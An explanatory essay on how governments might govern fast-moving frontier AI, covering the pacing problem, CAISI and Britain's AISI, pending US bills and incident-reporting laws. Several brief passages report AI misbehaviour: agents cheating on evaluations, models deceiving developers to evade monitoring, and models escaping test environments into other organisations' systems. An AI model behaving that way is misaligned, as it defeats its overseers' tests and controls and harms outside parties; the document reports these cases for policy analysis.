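# Regulatory imagination: institutional proposals for governing fast-moving AI

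## Why lawmakers and regulators fall behind AI

Governments regulate new technologies with institutions that they mostly built for slower ones. Legislatures pass laws, agencies fill in the detail and enforce them, and courts settle disputes. Advanced AI strains this arrangement because a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, replace them every few months, and know far more about them than any official does. AI laws call these companies frontier developers and define them by computing power, revenue or both. To make rules and enforce them well, a government needs staff, knowledge, money and legal powers, together called regulatory capacity, and it has only as much of this as it has paid for.

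"Regulatory imagination" means the readiness to design institutions that would cope better with fast-moving AI. Some of these designs are old, such as a law with an expiry date, and others are recent, such as a government team that tests AI models. Their supporters tend to start from the complaint that the law cannot keep up, but this complaint combines several different problems. A remedy for one may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

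### Statutes, rules, orders and accords

How far a government lags behind AI depends partly on the legal instrument it uses. To enact a US statute, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. A contested statute can take years to pass, and a bill that has not passed dies when the two-year Congress ends. A statute stays in force until Congress amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down.

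An agency rule also binds companies, but an agency writes it under a power granted by statute. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final version with its reasons. This commonly takes several years, and one year is quick. To withdraw the rule, the agency must usually repeat these steps and justify the change. Courts can annul the rule, and Congress can override it by statute.

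A president can issue an executive order in a day, but the order directs federal agencies and cannot put new duties on private companies unless the Constitution or an existing statute grants that power. The next president can revoke it just as quickly. Joe Biden signed a long order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A voluntary accord, such as the September 2026 accord on what frontier developers tell the US government, needs only the consent of those who join. They can conclude it in weeks, but a company that withdraws usually faces embarrassment and no legal penalty.

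The policy tools that governments can use quickly are weak because they are easy to undo. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), US policy on AI under Trump had, as of October 2026, relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Companies can abandon such pledges, and a later president can revoke the orders.

### Knowledge, speed and correction

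Information asymmetry means that the regulated company knows much more than the regulator about what matters. A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, what its own tests found, and what its unreleased models can do. An outside official knows only what the company publishes or must disclose by law. There is also plenty that nobody knows, including the company, such as how a new model will affect employment in five years. A duty to report reduces the asymmetry but can't provide information the company doesn't have.

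Officials who lack knowledge tend to rely on the industry's, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the industry it oversees. Capture doesn't require bribery. It may be enough that officials hear mostly from companies, recruit from them, and expect to work for them later. Legislators face a similar problem. Brennen and Perault (2024), in the Brookings Institution essay *Experimenting with experimentation*, recall the antitrust bills that Congress considered in 2021 and 2022. Companies and trade associations argued that the bills would damage American competitiveness, a claim that was hard to refute. Legislators who couldn't check it independently could only decide whom to trust.

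The speed deficit is known as the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Better information does not close this gap, because members of Congress can understand a problem and still not get a bill to a vote. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senator Richard Durbin, whom Brennen and Perault quote, told a hearing on AI that when it comes to rapid technological change "we're not designed for that", and added that the founders had created the Senate for the opposite purpose.

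Durbin's explanation is right but incomplete, and it is rather easy on legislators. California, New York and Illinois, whose legislatures also have committees and two chambers, have all enacted laws on frontier AI, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of the delay in Washington therefore comes from the design of Congress, and some from disagreement about whether to regulate at all, which no redesign would remove.

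A law that is wrong from the start or goes out of date stays in force until somebody with the authority to change it finds the time and the votes. For example, US federal safety rules require the driver of a commercial truck that stops on a highway or its shoulder to put out warning devices, typically reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On an ordinary two-way road, one goes close to the truck and the others about 100 feet (30 metres) away in each direction. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this.

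In 2023 two developers of self-driving vehicles, Aurora and Waymo, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles behind the truck. The agency refused at the end of 2024, saying the companies had not shown that the beacons were as safe. Aurora went to court, and in October 2025 the agency granted it a temporary waiver. The agency had reason to be cautious, since a triangle well behind a truck may warn a motorist sooner than a light on the truck itself. But even a temporary answer about a warning light took more than two and a half years, and an agency rule is easier to change than a statute. The delay occurred even though the agency knew that the rule made little sense for a truck without a driver.

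### Why timing is hard

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s that examined the motor car and decided its worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Exhaust fumes on a modern scale, and towns that are hard to live in without a car, came decades later.

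Collingridge wanted to keep choices easy to reverse, so that people could act on what they learned. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His dilemma concerns technology and the correction deficit concerns law, but each can make the other worse. A rule that legislators write early, before they understand the technology, may turn out to be as hard to change as the industry that has since adapted to it.

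The dilemma fits AI only in part. The dependence of businesses and public services on AI models becomes entrenched, as a road network does, but a single model does not, because its maker replaces it within a year or so. Governments also sometimes wait for reasons other than ignorance. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, describes how the Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Opinion shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking.

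Brennen and Perault argue that individual legislators face two related barriers, uncertainty and permanence. If an opponent says that a bill will weaken privacy or cybersecurity, its sponsor often has no contrary evidence. If the opponent turns out to be right, the mistake will last, because passing a second law to repair the first is as hard as passing the first one was. Each barrier makes the other worse. A legislator could accept either one alone, but a law that has uncertain effects and is hard to repeal is politically risky for anyone who has to answer for it at an election.

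Brennen and Perault give the example of SESTA-FOSTA, which Congress passed to curb sex trafficking. The law narrowed Section 230, the provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They write that it has unintentionally harmed sex workers, and that it remains in force with little chance of amendment. Uncertainty can also lead a court to block a law after it passes. When a federal judge blocked a California law on children's safety online, she noted repeatedly that the state had produced too little evidence to connect particular provisions with the wellbeing of minors.

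Brennen and Perault favour testing laws for fixed periods, including through "policy product trials" that try out a new rule and a new product together. They acknowledge that uncertainty and permanence are only the barriers they think legislators could realistically lower, and that the filibuster, the First Amendment, opponents' campaigns and political division would remain. They say less about the benefits of permanence. A company will spend money to comply with a rule it expects to last, and making a protection easy for the public to improve also makes it easy for an industry to remove.

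### US federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
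- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to safety standards that the government sets.

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a forerunner to her bill, the Great American AI Act. It was a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Trump had signed an executive order on AI safety days earlier, as Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the draft's first title dealt with frontier AI. That title defined independent verification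 organisations, private bodies that the government would license to audit AI developers. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on such organisations. The draft would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Without that basis, a later administration could close CAISI much as it could revoke an executive order.

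Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, drew the most criticism. The draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought three state laws on frontier developers could be among those preempted. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

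On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. A release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes it as part of the same framework. According to the publication Policy Gradients, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally have let states keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not signed on to, does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the two rival proposals. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

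The timelines of two US bills illustrate the pacing problem. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly called fast for Congress. More than four months later, it was still a proposal. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress passed it, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for another 18 months. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities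 at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Meanwhile the executive branch has acted on its own. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would instead address the pacing problem by slowing the technology, letting CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds.

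### Which proposal addresses which deficit

Three of the main proposals address the knowledge deficit. The first puts technologists in teams inside government bodies, where they can test models or advise on rules. The second sets up channels for frontier developers to report information to officials, which directly reduces the information asymmetry if somebody in government can interpret the reports. The third gives legislators expert advisers who do not depend on the industry, which also lowers the risk of capture.

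Lawmakers and regulators can correct rules through sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and retrospective reviews, which are planned assessments of whether a rule in force has achieved its purpose. A policy experiment, which is a temporary and controlled trial of a new rule, can help with correction and also produce evidence that neither companies nor officials had before. So can a regulatory sandbox, in which chosen firms test products under supervision for a limited time. A sandbox can also excuse a firm from an outdated requirement, much as Aurora's waiver did, during the slower process of amending the rule.

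Speed has the fewest direct remedies, and most of the help is indirect. Technical teams let an agency respond sooner, and legislators may be more willing to vote for a law if they know it will expire. A sunrise clause, by contrast, adds delay to gain capacity. It keeps a law from taking effect until a stated condition is met, such as the regulator being staffed. People who agree that AI needs rules disagree about whether to accept this trade.

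## Technical teams inside government agencies

A government that knows less about AI than the companies it oversees can hire people who understand the technology. A technical team is a unit of technologists inside a government body that may test models, build services or advise on rules. Governments also call such units innovation offices, labs or institutes. They differ from advisory committees, whose members have other jobs and meet a few times a year, and from experts who answer to the legislature.

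Most teams do one of four things: test AI models, build digital services, advise firms on existing rules, or press regulators to move faster. People who argue for one kind of team often cite the successes of another, which can mislead. For example, a team that rescues a government website shows that good engineers will work for the state, but not that the state can evaluate a frontier model.

### Teams that test models

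The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department rebranded it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He prefers "super intelligence", and CAISI has since become CAISSI, though the old abbreviation is still common.

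NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the duties of the centre, which now goes by that name. The centre writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. The list does not include any power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release.

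ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that CAISI is spreading over two years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the work the administration has assigned CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

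The centre's published work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. That month the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The White House had also removed one of the centre's directors, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

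Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models before and after release, publishes research, and gives away Inspect, its evaluation software. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The ratios are based on different figures for CAISI's budget, but both imply that AISI's is $80 million to $90 million a year.

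AISI's extra money seems to produce results. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This measure is imperfect, since CAISI may report findings to a company that the company never publishes, but it is one of the few public comparisons of the two bodies' work on the same models.

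### Teams that build services, advise firms or press regulators

18F, a technology team, opened in 2014 inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. It had no power over other agencies, which hired it to build websites and software and paid fees meant to cover its costs. Its work included Login.gov, a single account for many federal services, and a shared design system for federal websites. The GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch. The GSA closed 18F on 1 March 2025 and dismissed its staff of around 90.

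The US Digital Service also dates from 2014. It was part of the Executive Office of the President, so its engineers had White House backing when they worked with an agency, but they could not give orders there. It grew to roughly 200 people, and Congress gave it an extra $200 million in 2021. It helped rebuild the Department of Veterans Affairs website and create the site where households ordered free COVID tests. On 20 January 2025, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and based Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign there. The administration dismissed dozens of the original staff the next month, and 21 others resigned in protest.

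Other teams explain the rules to firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates finance in Britain, has run innovation services since 2014. Their staff tell a firm with a new product how the existing rules probably apply, and some firms then test the product in the FCA's regulatory sandbox. The advice does not bind the FCA, but the FCA can license and fine firms. Industry fees pay for the whole FCA, which employs about 5,000 people.

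A 2024 statute created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which has a handful of staff in the state's commerce department. The office studies one use of AI at a time, can arrange temporary relief from state rules, and recommends legislation. Its first subject was mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data.

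The UK Regulatory Innovation Office works to reduce regulatory delays for new products. The government opened it in October 2024, in the same department as AISI, and later appointed David Willetts, a former science minister, as its chair. It began with four fields: engineering biology, space, AI in healthcare, and autonomous technology such as drones. It has no statutory powers and cannot instruct a regulator. Its small staff find rules that delay products, bring together regulators with overlapping duties, and direct modest grants towards trials, while ministers press regulators to act. The office helps most when a regulator is slow from habit or lack of money. It can do less about delays required by statute, and it does not itself judge whether a product is safe.

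### The case for expertise inside government

The argument for technical teams has three premises:

- Regulating AI takes technical expertise that is scarce.
- Contractors and the companies themselves cannot replace expertise held inside government.
- What the team finds will reach the people who decide.

All three have to hold if a technical team is to improve regulation, and the evidence for them is uneven.

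A clerk can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but judging whether the framework is any good takes someone who understands the model. Bullock describes how Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework. An expert working for the state could identify what is missing, but the law gives the state no realistic way to make xAI add it.

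Testing takes more skill than reading documents. CAISI's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. An agent that finds a published solution online looks more capable than it is, and an inexperienced tester may not notice. Teams with this skill are hard to assemble quickly. In April 2023, Britain announced the taskforce that became AISI. Even with generous funding and the prime minister's support, it took about a year to publish its first results on leading models. This fits Bullock's view that a government cannot realistically build such capacity in days or even months.

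The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, by John Nay and Troy Paredes, extends the argument to agencies that oversee finance, food or energy. They want an agency's lawyers to work with AI engineers on tasks such as measuring how well a model interprets legal duties. Both work for Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance. Their main aim is to make old rules workable for firms that use AI, which is closer to the Regulatory Innovation Office's job than to CAISI's.

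HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, is the usual evidence against relying on contractors, but it more clearly shows the value of putting capable people in charge of them. Dozens of contractors built the site, nobody in government with the right skills was in charge of the whole project, and only six people managed to enrol on its first day in October 2013. A small group of engineers then helped repair it in about two months, and the White House created the US Digital Service the following year. Most of those engineers came from technology companies, and contractors continued to write much of the code, so the repair is weaker evidence that the people in charge have to be permanent officials.

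For frontier AI, the contractors would be auditors. Bullock expects trouble in Illinois because companies there will pay their own auditors and can favour the least demanding ones. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest, which also takes expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private auditing industry that does not yet exist. Outsiders can probably do much of the testing, but the government needs people who can judge its quality.

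The weakest-supported premise, at least in Washington, is that findings reach the people who decide. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which, Bullock explains, in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. CAISI is part of the same department and, according to Transformer, seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations apparently mattered little.

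AISI has no more legal power, but it appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This influence depends on appointments and working relationships, so a new prime minister could end much of it without changing any law. Utah's office had a tiny fraction of AISI's resources, but its task was easier because it reported to a legislature that had asked for its advice and was ready to pass a bill.

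The White House has since brought CAISI closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Supporters told ABC News closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

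A team inside the White House is more likely to be heard, but it has less freedom to report unwelcome findings. Publication used to give CAISI another route to influence, because legislators and journalists could act on a report that officials ignored. In June the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) released a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing.

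### Pay, ties to industry and closure

A common objection is that governments cannot afford the people they need. The General Schedule, the ordinary US federal pay scale, stops a little below $200,000 a year, and senior researchers at frontier developers can earn many times that. The usual reply is to propose special hiring authority, which lets an agency recruit outside the normal procedures and pay above the scale. The June draft would have given CAISI this authority for "critical technical experts", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. NIST already has a similar authority, which a Senate bill would extend to 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

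An agency that is allowed to pay more still needs the budget to do so. If one specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 25 people and leaves nothing for computing. Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they think matters, though they may be less willing if nobody uses their results. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer writes that many people consider its small staff among the best technical talent in Washington.

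Recruiting from industry also risks regulatory capture. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit with shares in a frontier developer must usually sell them or stay out of decisions about that company. Waiting periods before officials can join companies they oversaw would reduce the risk further, but each restriction shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Industry ties can also contribute to an official's dismissal. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was dismissed partly because of the administration's hostility to that company.

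A new administration can also close a team that has no basis in statute, as happened with 18F. Like the Great American AI Act, Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI that basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A statute would protect CAISI from abolition but not from most of what happened to it in 2026. Under the June draft, the Commerce Secretary would still have appointed the director, and an administration could still have changed directors, reassigned senior staff and ignored test results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has had a statutory basis since 2010, but the Trump administration halted most of its work in February 2025. The US Digital Service survived in name, but the administration gave it a different purpose. A team that Congress wants to protect needs secure funding,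 a director whom officials cannot dismiss at will, and perhaps a legal duty to publish.

CAISI's mandate also contains a conflict. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asks it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, but the same staff must also assess whether that technology is dangerous. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State for a similar reason, since Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The counterargument is that CAISI needs a friendly relationship with industry to get access to models, though this applies only while access is voluntary.

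### Whether the testers should also regulate

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued against turning a testing body into a regulator. It proposed a statute to make AISI an independent technical body with operational freedom, and said regulatory powers would undermine the trust on which AISI's relations with industry depend. A company that shows testers an unreleased model and discusses its weaknesses frankly may say much less to people who can fine it. The paper based this arrangement on the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers.

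This division of labour works only if there is an enforcer that can understand the testers, and in 2024 it barely worked. According to the same paper, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to build up existing regulators' capabilities. No British regulator is responsible for frontier models as such, so AISI could find a danger that no enforcement body has a clear duty to deal with.

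Experience in other industries suggests that companies cooperate with regulators when they need something from them. Firms want a licence from the FCA, so they bring unfinished products to its innovation services even though it can fine them. Nuclear operators accept government inspectors on site because the law requires it. The Tony Blair Institute's worry is still reasonable, since no law can require a company to volunteer a suspicion it has not written down. But CAISI's history weakens the argument that a testing body protects its standing by staying out of regulation, because CAISI lost much of its influence despite never having regulatory powers.

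US aviation offers a middle course. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can impose rules on airlines. The government must formally answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses them. A similar duty to answer CAISI's findings would have been useful in June 2026, without requiring CAISI to punish anyone.

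American bills differ on whether CAISI should regulate as well as test. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, which is not a regulator, and given it the power to make rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead have assigned rulemaking, incident reports and the licensing of auditors to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That would have left CAISI freer to remain a testing body. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, gives CAISI regulatory powers in a system where government evaluators also do the testing.

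### A dangerous capability before release

Suppose CAISI's staff test an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement and find that it can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. CAISI can tell the developer, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies. It cannot order the developer to delay the release or hand over more information. If the administration still forbids it to publish its findings, it cannot warn the public. The developer decides whether to release the model unless someone more powerful intervenes.

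The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme, under the National Security Agency, to test models for hacking ability before release. The administration finished a testing framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, is at the top of this arrangement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Transformer reports that the administration has already delayed one model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6, before approving it.

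The government can therefore stop a model if the president's advisers want to, but it has no settled procedure for doing so. Bullock calls the powers used against Fable 5 potentially questionable in law and not designed for anything like frontier AI, and he notes that Anthropic got no due process. A developer can't know in advance which findings would lead to a ban, and CAISI's testers have no way to tell whether anyone will act on what they find.

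The main proposals would change this to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | What could follow a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI informs the developer and other agencies; any order must come from elsewhere |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, as now | No new power to block, but CAISI gains a basis in statute |
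| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI and the auditors it licenses | Auditors report to CAISI and refer violations to attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government withholds the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block the model |

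The June draft would have helped less than its length suggests. It would have required auditors to refer any case of imminent catastrophic risk, as DLA Piper explains, and allowed courts to impose civil penalties for violations. But Bullock found it unclear whether a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records would also have had to act on the auditor's advice. In the power station example, a company might have released the model against that advice without breaking the law.

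The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of these proposals, and Hashim and colleagues point out that its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release. A model that can break into power stations is dangerous even when it runs only inside the company, because it could escape its controls or a thief could copy it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the Commerce Secretary's emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect well before most of the testing system, so the Secretary would at first have to rely on whatever evidence CAISI could already gather.

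Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers models that are already running. The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Recognising such an emergency would take the kind of staff that CAISI employs.

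Legal powers are also less effective when testers cannot keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of every frontier model, but would let the developer release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. With too few staff, CAISI would miss deadlines and the requirement would become a formality. If the deadline were removed, models would have to wait for evaluation, and companies would have good reason to complain about the delay.

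To address this, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. Obernolte has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, as reported on FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. But an authorisation only permits spending. Congress must appropriate the money separately, and CAISI's appropriation is $10 million.

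When the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June, some members wanted to raise CAISI's authorized funding towards $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped them, because a bill cannot exceed the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20 million for CAISI. The committee approved the bill at that ceiling. Even if the bill became law and Congress appropriated the full amount, CAISI would have about a quarter of AISI's budget.

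## What frontier developers tell the government

CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. No federal law on frontier AI requires a company to tell officials if its model is stolen, or if an AI agent misbehaves while the company's own engineers are using it. Most proposals to reduce the information asymmetry address how such incidents should be disclosed, and to whom.

### Six channels

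In a public disclosure, a company publishes information such as its safety framework (its plan for handling severe risks) or the test results for a new model. A confidential report goes to a named agency, so it can contain more. An incident report follows an event such as the theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief needs to run a copy.

Access before release lets government testers run the model themselves. Government evaluators working inside a company can also examine its records and models it never releases. Licensed private auditors do similar work for a fee and pass on what they find.

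| Channel | Who sees the information | When | How far they can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Usually on release | Only against other public evidence |
| Confidential report | One agency | On a schedule | Poorly, unless the agency can demand records |
| Incident report | An agency, sometimes the public later | Hours or days after the company notices | Well if there are outside victims, poorly if not |
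| Access before release | Government testers | Days or weeks before release | Well for what the model does, poorly for how the company uses it |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Government staff | Throughout development | Well, if they can open any record |
| Licensed private auditors | The auditor, then a regulator | At each audit | Well, if somebody also checks the auditor |

The company controls the wording of its disclosures and reports. A tester with access to the model can disprove a claim that the model cannot write working malware, but cannot see whether managers ignored a warning about it. A review that begins 30 days before release may start well after the developer's own staff began using the model.

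### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they redact and keep the full text for five years.

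Developers have two further duties to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

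California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes events that probably fall outside it. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. These were some of the most informative AI failures of the year, but a model that breaks into a company's computers without injuring anyone does not clearly meet the definition.

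New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department has experience with similar reports, since banks and insurers have for years had to report hacking incidents to it within 72 hours. But neither state's law gives officials a right to test a model, so officials in both states rely heavily on the developer's own account.

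### The federal order of June 2026

Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to cooperate. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four steps:

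1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
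4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before the model spreads.

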